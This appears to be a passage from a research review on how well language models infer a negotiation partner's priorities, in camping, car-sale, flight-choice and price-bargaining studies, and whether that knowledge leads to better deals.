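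A human expert, one of the paper's authors, did better than the model. On 100 camping conversations, she got the whole preference order right 75% of the time after five utterances, compared with 66% for the model. Some conversations gave both of them little evidence, because people began with small talk or discussed only their top priority. The model had more trouble than the expert when people hinted at a preference in reply to their partner, or gave up a valued item out of sympathy.

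The model predicted a camper's full order of priorities more accurately when the two campers had similar priorities (68.8%) than when they had different ones (60.3%). Chawla and colleagues expected this, because competing people state their preferences and make offers more often. Similar priorities could also hide errors in which the model confused one camper's wishes with the other's. The model was least accurate when the campers had the most to gain from trading.

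### What language models added

*Are LLMs Effective Negotiators?* (Kwon, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) tested whether six language models, without training on the task, could identify the partner's highest and lowest priorities from whole camping conversations. GPT-4 identified the highest priority correctly 79% of the time and the lowest 69% of the time. GPT-3.5 scored 70% and 52%, and the four smaller models, from the Mistral, Vicuna and Wizard families, scored between 31% and 48%.

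Another table in the same paper lists GPT-4's score on the lowest priority as 75%, but that matches its score for recalling its own lowest priority, so 69% is probably the right figure. The percentages are consistent with a test set of 120 conversations, which would put the margin of error on GPT-4's 79% for the highest priority at about seven points. Flan-T5, a much smaller model that the researchers trained for the task, scored 72% on both the highest and lowest priorities. The researchers' statistical test found that GPT-4's lead on the highest priority could be due to chance.

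Cui and Lin later compared the Llama models described earlier with the 2022 ranking model, using the average that gives more weight to early utterances. The table shows the results.

| Method | Partner's utterances read | Top priority right | Whole order right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random order | any number | 33% | 17% |
| Llama 70B, prompted | 1 to 5, weighted average | 63% | 37% |
| Ranking model from 2022 | 1 to 5, weighted average | 70% | 49% |
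| Llama-3.1-8B, trained on the task | 1 to 5, weighted average | 76% | 54% |
| Ranking model from 2022 | first 5 | 83% | 64% |
| GPT-3.5, prompted | all | 70% | not reported |
| GPT-4, prompted | all | 79% | not reported |

Training on the task mattered more than size. The trained 8B model beat the prompted 70B model by 13 points on the top priority, and the ranking model from 2022 did about as well as GPT-4. The scores come from different selections of conversations, so small gaps mean little. None of these models is current. A newer one could well do better, but CaSiNo has been public since 2021, so a high score might partly reflect conversations in its training data.

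The version that Cui and Lin trained to report probabilities was overconfident. Over 1,054 turns, the order it rated most likely was right 52% of the time, but it gave that order an average probability of 73%. On the first turn, its Brier score was slightly worse than if it had given all six orders equal probability. A landlord's model with this fault would act on a guess before the tenant had said anything useful.

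Kwon and colleagues found that as conversations grew longer, the models they tested got better at identifying the partner's priorities but worse at recalling their own. Before the dialogue began, GPT-4 always named its own highest and lowest priorities correctly. With the dialogue in its prompt, it named the highest correctly 90% of the time and the lowest 75% of the time. Kwon and colleagues suggest that the models give more weight to recent text, which would favour the partner's latest remarks over the instructions at the start.

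In the same study, models did much worse on a different collection of conversations, in which a recruiter and a job applicant negotiate five issues, including salary and days off. When asked for the recruiter's top priority, the models that gave enough valid answers to score were right 19% to 20% of the time, the same as chance. GPT-4 didn't give enough valid answers. Even the trained Flan-T5 scored only 20%, so these conversations may contain few clues about which issue matters most. Kwon and colleagues left these conversations out of their average for this skill, so the average covers only the campers' negotiations.

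### Satisfaction is harder to read than priorities

After the camping negotiations, participants rated how satisfied they were and how much they liked their partner, each on a five-point scale. Kwon and colleagues asked the models to predict the partner's answers. GPT-4 predicted the right satisfaction rating 52% of the time, while always giving the most common answer would have been right 43% of the time. GPT-4's predictions had a correlation of 0.36 with the real ratings.

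GPT-4 correctly predicted how much campers liked their negotiating partner only 31% of the time, while always giving the most common answer would have been right 52% of the time. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.42 with the campers' actual answers, so it could partly tell who liked their partner more but misjudged how much. When campers reported liking their partner a lot, GPT-4 predicted a neutral or mildly positive answer more than half the time.

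These ratings depend on things that issue weights don't capture. Two campers could have the same priorities and get the same deal, yet one might be pleased and the other feel pushed around. A model could infer their priorities perfectly and still not know which camper was pleased.

### When people choose the flights

In the flight study, Qiu and colleagues also tested their models on the 500 people who rated their own preferences before choosing. The researchers made 50 lists of five choices and gave each list to ten people. They required everyone to think for at least 30 seconds before choosing and told them to stick to their ratings.

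Even so, only 60% of people's choices matched the flight their ratings implied, compared with 33% by chance. A model that knew someone's ratings exactly and applied the researchers' formula would therefore have predicted only 60% of their choices. People may have chosen carelessly or not known their own preferences well, but the formula may also be at fault. It allows only five strengths of preference for each feature and adds them up, so it can't represent someone who accepts any price up to a limit and then refuses to pay more.

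The untrained models did surprisingly well with real people after a single choice but didn't improve with more choices. They did well largely because their predictions already reflected what people usually want. When Qiu and colleagues kept only the simulated users whose preferences matched ones real people had reported, untrained Gemma's accuracy rose from 37% to about 60%.

The models that had learned from the Bayesian reasoner improved from round to round with human users. They consistently beat the models trained on correct answers, but beat the untrained models only in some model families. They were also more accurate than the exact reasoner, whose rule doesn't allow for inconsistent choices.

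Bayesian-trained Gemma had a larger lead over untrained Gemma with people whose choices matched their ratings at least four times out of five, who supplied about 40% of the records. When the researchers scored Gemma on new choices calculated from people's ratings, the untrained version began with the best predictions but got worse as it saw more real choices, and the Bayesian-trained version finished ahead. This is direct evidence that training on simulated users can help a model learn about real people, at least when those people have no reason to bluff.

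### Negotiating with a person in the room

In all these tests, the model read or watched but didn't bargain. A live negotiator can ask which issue matters most, which might make the task easier, but its own offers also affect what the person does next. People may also talk to a machine differently than they do to each other. Vaccaro and Curhan describe the evidence on this as mixed, with some studies finding close links between human and AI negotiations and others important differences.

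In *PieArena*, by Zhu and colleagues, trained business-school students negotiated live with language models and with each other. A representative frontier model matched or beat the students. The study also measured how well models followed instructions, did arithmetic and kept a good reputation. None of these measures shows whether a model knew what its human partner wanted. A model could win good terms just by bargaining hard.

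The robot in the holiday study estimated each student's preferences, although the paper doesn't describe its negotiating software as a language model. The published results cover the deals, the students' offers and their opinions of the robot, but not how accurate the estimates were. The students' average rating of whether the robot had modelled their preferences accurately was 3.65 out of 5 when it adapted to their facial expressions and 3.33 when it didn't.

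The method for estimating preferences was the same in both sessions. The researchers suggest a halo effect, in which a robot that seems to notice someone's feelings also seems to understand their priorities. The estimates may have differed a little, because the students made different offers in the two sessions. A person's feeling of being understood is no substitute for comparing the estimate with their actual preferences.

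## Does knowing the partner's preferences lead to better agreements?

Knowing what the other side wants can make a deal better for the two sides combined, but language models often fail to use that knowledge to benefit themselves. In simulated car sales, giving the seller a list of the buyer's priorities helped the buyer and, if anything, hurt the seller. All the experiments in this section are simulations in which language models bargain against programs or each other.

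### How a trade creates value

Suppose the tenant and the landlord are about to split every difference and agree on $1,500, 15 June and 18 months. The table shows what happens if they make three changes, one after another.

| Deal | Worth to tenant | Worth to landlord | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split every difference | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Move the date to 1 June | 0.65 | 0.45 | 1.10 |
| Lengthen the lease to 24 months | 0.55 | 0.75 | 1.30 |
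| Cut the rent to $1,400 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 1.40 |

The first two changes make up a trade that leaves both sides better off. The landlord concedes the date, which the tenant values three times as much, and asks for a longer lease, which the landlord values three times as much.

The rent cut also raises the combined value, because the tenant values it more than the landlord does, but the landlord gets nothing in return. A model that understood the tenant perfectly could therefore increase the combined value and still bargain badly for its own side.

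### Telling the seller what the buyer wants

The inefficient deals in Li and colleagues' simulations could have happened because the models misread their partners or because they failed to use what they knew. In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino and colleagues separated these two explanations by telling some negotiators their partner's preferences.

A buyer and a seller, both running on Qwen3-235B, negotiated ten terms of a car purchase, including price, delivery, colour and warranty. Each negotiation used new random weights for the terms. Depending on the condition, neither side, one side or both received a list of the other's priorities, sorted into critical, important and flexible. The researchers ran 100 negotiations per condition and repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-R1. In the table, a utility of 0 is a side's walk-away point and 1 is its ideal deal.

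| Model | Who got the list | Buyer's utility | Seller's utility | Combined | Failed deals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | Neither | 0.650 | 0.446 | 1.096 | 13% |
| Qwen3-235B | Buyer | 0.666 | 0.440 | 1.106 | 12% |
| Qwen3-235B | Seller | 0.719 | 0.402 | 1.120 | 22% |
| Qwen3-235B | Both | 0.729 | 0.419 | 1.148 | 14% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Neither | 0.640 | 0.411 | 1.051 | 11% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Buyer | 0.627 | 0.448 | 1.075 | 5% |
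| DeepSeek-R1 | Seller | 0.710 | 0.395 | 1.105 | 10% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Both | 0.681 | 0.440 | 1.120 | 8% |

With Qwen3-235B, telling only the seller the partner's preferences raised the buyer's utility by 0.069 and lowered the seller's by 0.044. The buyer's gain is more than three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance. The seller's loss is only about 1.7 standard errors, and with DeepSeek-R1 it was smaller, at 0.016. It is therefore safer to conclude that knowing the buyer's preferences didn't help the seller than that it hurt.

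The averages seem to cover only negotiations that ended in agreement. If each failed negotiation counts as 0, giving the Qwen seller the list lowers the seller's average from 0.39 to 0.31, leaves the buyer's almost unchanged and reduces the combined value from 0.95 to 0.87. But the failure rates are noisy. Without the list, 13% of Qwen negotiations failed in the first set, but only 5% failed in a second set of 100 with apparently the same set-up. DeepSeek-R1's failure rate hardly changed when the seller got the list.

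Agreements improved most clearly when both sides were informed. In the second set of Qwen negotiations, the average distance from the nearest Pareto-efficient deal fell from 0.084 to 0.053, and with DeepSeek-R1 it fell from 0.109 to 0.074. Both changes are more than three standard errors. Full agreement was also more common in Konishi and colleagues' six-party talks when agents used Bayesian estimates of each other's preferences.

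### Conceding without asking for anything back

The informed negotiators were given a list of their partner's preferences and told to use it by pushing for things the partner didn't care about and never conceding anything for free. By the middle of the negotiation, about 70% of the beliefs they had expressed about their partner were correct. Uninformed negotiators were less accurate but still above chance. Their accuracy is better evidence of inference because they had no list, whereas the 70% mostly shows that the models could read and repeat one.

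When the buyer and seller wanted different options for the car model, interior, warranty or service package, the buyer got their choice 63% to 91% of the time. Sellers who gave up their preferred model or interior got almost the same price as sellers who didn't, with an average difference of less than $1,000.

Cosentino and colleagues used two measures to look for trades within each new offer. The first measures how far the offer moves towards what the model thinks its partner wants:

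concession = Σ max(0, d × Δ)

The sum covers every feature that the model mentions when reasoning about its partner. Δ is the change in the offer on that feature, and d is +1 or −1, depending on which direction the model thinks the partner prefers. The second measure looks at the K features that matter most to the model's own side:

own gain = (1/K) × Σ sign(θₖ) × Δₖ

Here θₖ is the model's own weight on feature k, and its sign gives the direction that benefits the model's side. Suppose the landlord's model moves the date from 15 June to 1 June because it infers that the tenant prefers the earlier date. The date has moved by half its range, so the concession is 0.5. Own gain is measured on the two issues with the largest weights for the landlord, lease and rent. It is 0 if nothing else changes, and 0.25 if the same offer also lengthens the lease from 18 to 24 months.

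When the models made a concession, their own gain was usually near zero or negative. If only one side knew its partner's preferences, that side tended to get the least in return for its concessions.

These measures can miss a good trade. If the landlord concedes the date now and the tenant offers a longer lease in reply, the landlord's own gain for that turn is still 0. The own-gain formula also ignores the size of the weights, so a rent cut of half the range would cancel out the longer lease in the formula, although the landlord loses only 0.15 on the rent and gains 0.30 on the lease. The final utilities don't have these problems, and they also show no benefit to informed sellers.

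### The first price and the trade template

Knowing the partner's weights couldn't help much with the price, because the final price mostly followed the first one mentioned.

Training may teach a model to open with concrete terms. In *Do Small Language Models Learn to Negotiate?*, Tabacof and Joglekar (2026) trained four Gemma 4 models as sellers, rewarding them for their own utility, and tested them against Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6-Terra. In the runs with the higher learning rate, the share of negotiations in which the two largest sellers named concrete terms in their first message rose from 2% to 77% for one and from 26% to nearly 100% for the other. The researchers couldn't tell whether this change caused the sellers' improvement, and the seller that improved most opened this way only 21% of the time.

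Cosentino and colleagues tried a simpler remedy. Before each offer, both sides had to fill in a template naming something to concede, something to demand and the package that combined them. Among informed Qwen negotiators, the distance from an efficient deal barely changed (0.053 without the template, 0.058 with it). Their failure rate rose from 13% to 20%, but this could be due to chance. DeepSeek-R1 showed no clear gain in efficiency either.

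The individual trades often made sense but conflicted with each other. In one negotiation, the buyer offered a 15% down payment in exchange for $7,000 for their old car. The seller then offered to include accessories if the value of the old car went back to $5,000. The template required one exchange at a time, so it gave neither side a plan for the whole deal.

### Poor strategy or an obliging seller?

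Cosentino and colleagues conclude that the models understand their partners but lack the strategy to benefit from that understanding. The models may instead be able to bargain harder but tend to accommodate their partners. An accommodating seller who learns what the buyer wants will give them more of it. Like the landlord's rent cut, this can raise the combined value while lowering the seller's own, and the agreed deals show that pattern.

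The prompt may have encouraged this. It told the models to maximise their own outcome, but it also said that making a deal was important and that any deal above their reservation value was better than none. The reservation value was the utility of the worst feasible contract, so almost any deal exceeded it.

*Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (2026) attributes excessive concessions to training on human feedback, which rewards politeness and cooperation. This would explain why models conceded too much as sellers, but as a buyer, Qwen3-235B tended to withhold what it inferred the seller wanted. Perhaps it learned that salespeople should please customers, rather than a general habit of accommodation. DeepSeek-R1 accommodated its partner in both roles.

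Model families also differ in how much they concede. In the simulated supply-chain talks in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, when each model bargained against a copy of itself, the buyer's average share of the gains was 70% for Qwen models, 50% for Gemini models and 40% for OpenAI models. Against other families, Qwen's strongest model was the weakest seller, keeping only 27% of the gains. The results for Qwen3-235B may therefore overstate how much a typical model gives away as a seller.

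Two tests that Cosentino and colleagues did not run could help separate the two explanations. In the first, researchers would give a model both sides' weights and reservation values and ask it, without any conversation, to find the deal that is best for the seller and still acceptable to the buyer. A model that can't find this deal lacks the necessary skill. If it finds the deal but never works towards it in a negotiation, the problem is either its disposition or its ability to plan over several turns. To separate those two causes, the second test would keep the information the same but remove the advice about reaching agreement. If the seller then made fewer one-sided concessions, this would point to disposition.

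The closest existing test comes from Zhang and colleagues' price negotiations. They measured the gap between each model and a near-optimal program, then gave the model either the exact posterior about its partner or the partner's true reservation value, urgency and stance. For Claude Opus 4.7, the posterior closed only 1% of the gap, but the true values closed all of it. For Grok 4.20, the posterior closed 18% and the true values closed the rest. For GPT-4o-mini, 98% of the gap remained even when the model was given the true values.

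Strong models can therefore exploit what they know about a partner, at least when the information is certain and price is the only issue. This is evidence against both a general inability to use such information and a fixed urge to please. But knowing a partner's reservation value makes price bargaining simple, because the model can ask for slightly less than that limit. In the car sales, the list didn't include a reservation value, and the models had to work out which terms to trade.

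Models that estimated their partner's preferences more accurately didn't reliably get better results in Zhang and colleagues' main test either. Grok 4.20 had the most accurate estimates but ranked ninth on the share of the available gain it won, while Gemini 3.1 Pro had the least accurate and ranked fifth. Across all 13 models, the rank correlation between accuracy and gain was only about 0.36.

Training results offer some support for the disposition explanation. At the lower learning rate, about 80% of the improvement in Tabacof and Joglekar's two largest seller models came from terms such as price, on which the two sides' interests conflict. Most of the improvement was value taken from the buyer, and the combined value didn't change detectably, as one would expect if training mainly made an obliging seller tougher. At the higher learning rate, the combined value rose by 0.035 and 0.042,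 so those sellers may also have learned to make better trades. None of the sellers knew the buyer's weights, so the experiment doesn't directly test how models use that knowledge.

Training can also make buyers tougher. In *Instructing LLMs to Negotiate using Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), a trained Qwen3-30B model scored 0.766 as a buyer, compared with 0.402 for GPT-5.4 with high reasoning effort.

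### Sellers who settle before learning anything

A model may also miss a better deal because it never tries to find out what the partner would accept. In *PrefBench*, Lei (2026) had three language models sell bundles of optional extras for a Mercedes to simulated buyers. The seller could see the list price, its own costs and a rough profile of the buyer, but not how much the buyer would pay. Each model faced the same 7,500 buyers and had up to five rounds to agree a price with each one.

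| Seller | Deals closed | Average profit | Average rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple concession rule | 73% | $14,774 | 1.71 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 99% | $6,749 | 1.03 |
| Random offers | 58% | $6,572 | 1.35 |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 99.9% | $5,980 | 1.00 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100% | $4,514 | 1.00 |

The concession rule started at about 2.2 times the list price and came down steadily towards 1.1 times. It lost over a quarter of the sales but earned more than twice as much as the best language model. The language models nearly always closed the deal in the first round, so they almost never saw a refusal from which they could have learned more about the buyer.

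The models' prices were more reasonable than their profits suggest. If every option in the catalogue was equally likely, the average bundle had a list price of about $13,700 and cost the seller half that. Charging the list price would then earn about $6,850 per sale, almost exactly what DeepSeek V4 Flash made. The rule did better because many of the simulated buyers would pay around twice the list price, which few real car buyers would do. But the models had five rounds to discover this and rarely used more than one.

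The models ran with reasoning turned off, but turning it on didn't seem to help. DeepSeek V4 Pro with reasoning averaged $5,232 over 100 negotiations and also stopped after one round. A more detailed prompt made DeepSeek V4 Flash close slightly more deals but cut its average profit to $4,143.

### Playing the negotiation out in advance

A possible remedy is to make the model test each move before making it. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inference-Time Computation via Opponent Simulation*, developed a method for negotiating repeatedly with the same opponent:

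1. A language model reads the earlier negotiations, summarises how the opponent behaves and plays the opponent's part.
2. The negotiating model drafts five possible moves, each based on a different strategy.
3. It plays out the rest of the negotiation after each move, against the simulated opponent.
4. It makes the move that earned it the most in the simulation.

The method was tested in two games against Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one, a seller with costs of 43 and a buyer with a budget of 63 bargain over a price. In the other, each side has 25 units of a resource it values at 0.5 each and 5 units of one it values at 2.5 each. The resource one side values less is the one the other values more, so both gain by swapping.

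The table shows each model's improvement over its ordinary play. "Judging" means that a language model picks the best of several moves without playing them out. The paper doesn't state the units, so the figures are most useful for comparing methods.

| Model | Method | Buyer | Seller | Swap, moving first | Swap, moving second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Thinking mode | +2.0 | −1.5 | +27.5 | −0.7 |
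| Claude Sonnet 4 | Judging | +0.7 | +2.1 | +20.7 | +1.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Simulation | +3.0 | +2.8 | +30.7 | +1.9 |
| Qwen3 | Thinking mode | −0.4 | +11.2 | −7.2 | +16.9 |
| Qwen3 | Judging | +4.1 | +18.1 | −0.1 | +24.7 |
| Qwen3 | Simulation | +10.0 | +18.5 | +9.0 | +29.7 |
| Llama 3.3 | Judging | −1.8 | +10.6 | −3.8 | +9.6 |
| Llama 3.3 | Simulation | +4.8 | +14.7 | +13.3 | +6.1 |

Simulation improved every model's results in every role, and no other method did better except for Llama 3.3 moving second in the swapping game. Some of the gaps between methods are small compared with the variation across the ten runs. In the swapping game, the combined value was highest when both sides used simulation, so the gains didn't come only from taking more of the partner's share.

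As a seller, Qwen3 got almost all of its improvement (18.1 out of 18.5) from judging moves without simulation. It could apparently recognise a better selling move when asked to compare several, but didn't make it by default. This fits a disposition to oblige the buyer better than an inability to sell well, although drafting several moves may also have given the model ideas it wouldn't otherwise have had. As a buyer, Qwen3 needed the simulation for more than half of its improvement.

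With Gemini 2.5 Flash as the negotiator, the method used about 11 times as much text as ordinary play when it compared four moves. Comparing ten moves used about 29 times as much text as ordinary play, for almost the same gain as comparing four.

*BEDA* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses a small program to estimate what the partner wants and knows, then uses those estimates to select the facts that the language model should include in its next message. In the camping negotiations, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 reached better deals with this method than with the others tested, even though the estimates were only 74% accurate. In a cooperative game about finding a mutual friend, GPT-4 succeeded 75.0% of the time without estimates, 76.0% with all the estimates in its prompt, and 82.5% when the estimates determined which facts it used.

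Simulation would be harder to use for the landlord, who may negotiate with a tenant only once. Without earlier negotiations to learn from, the model would have to base the simulated tenant on its own assumptions, including any assumption that the tenant shares the landlord's preferences.
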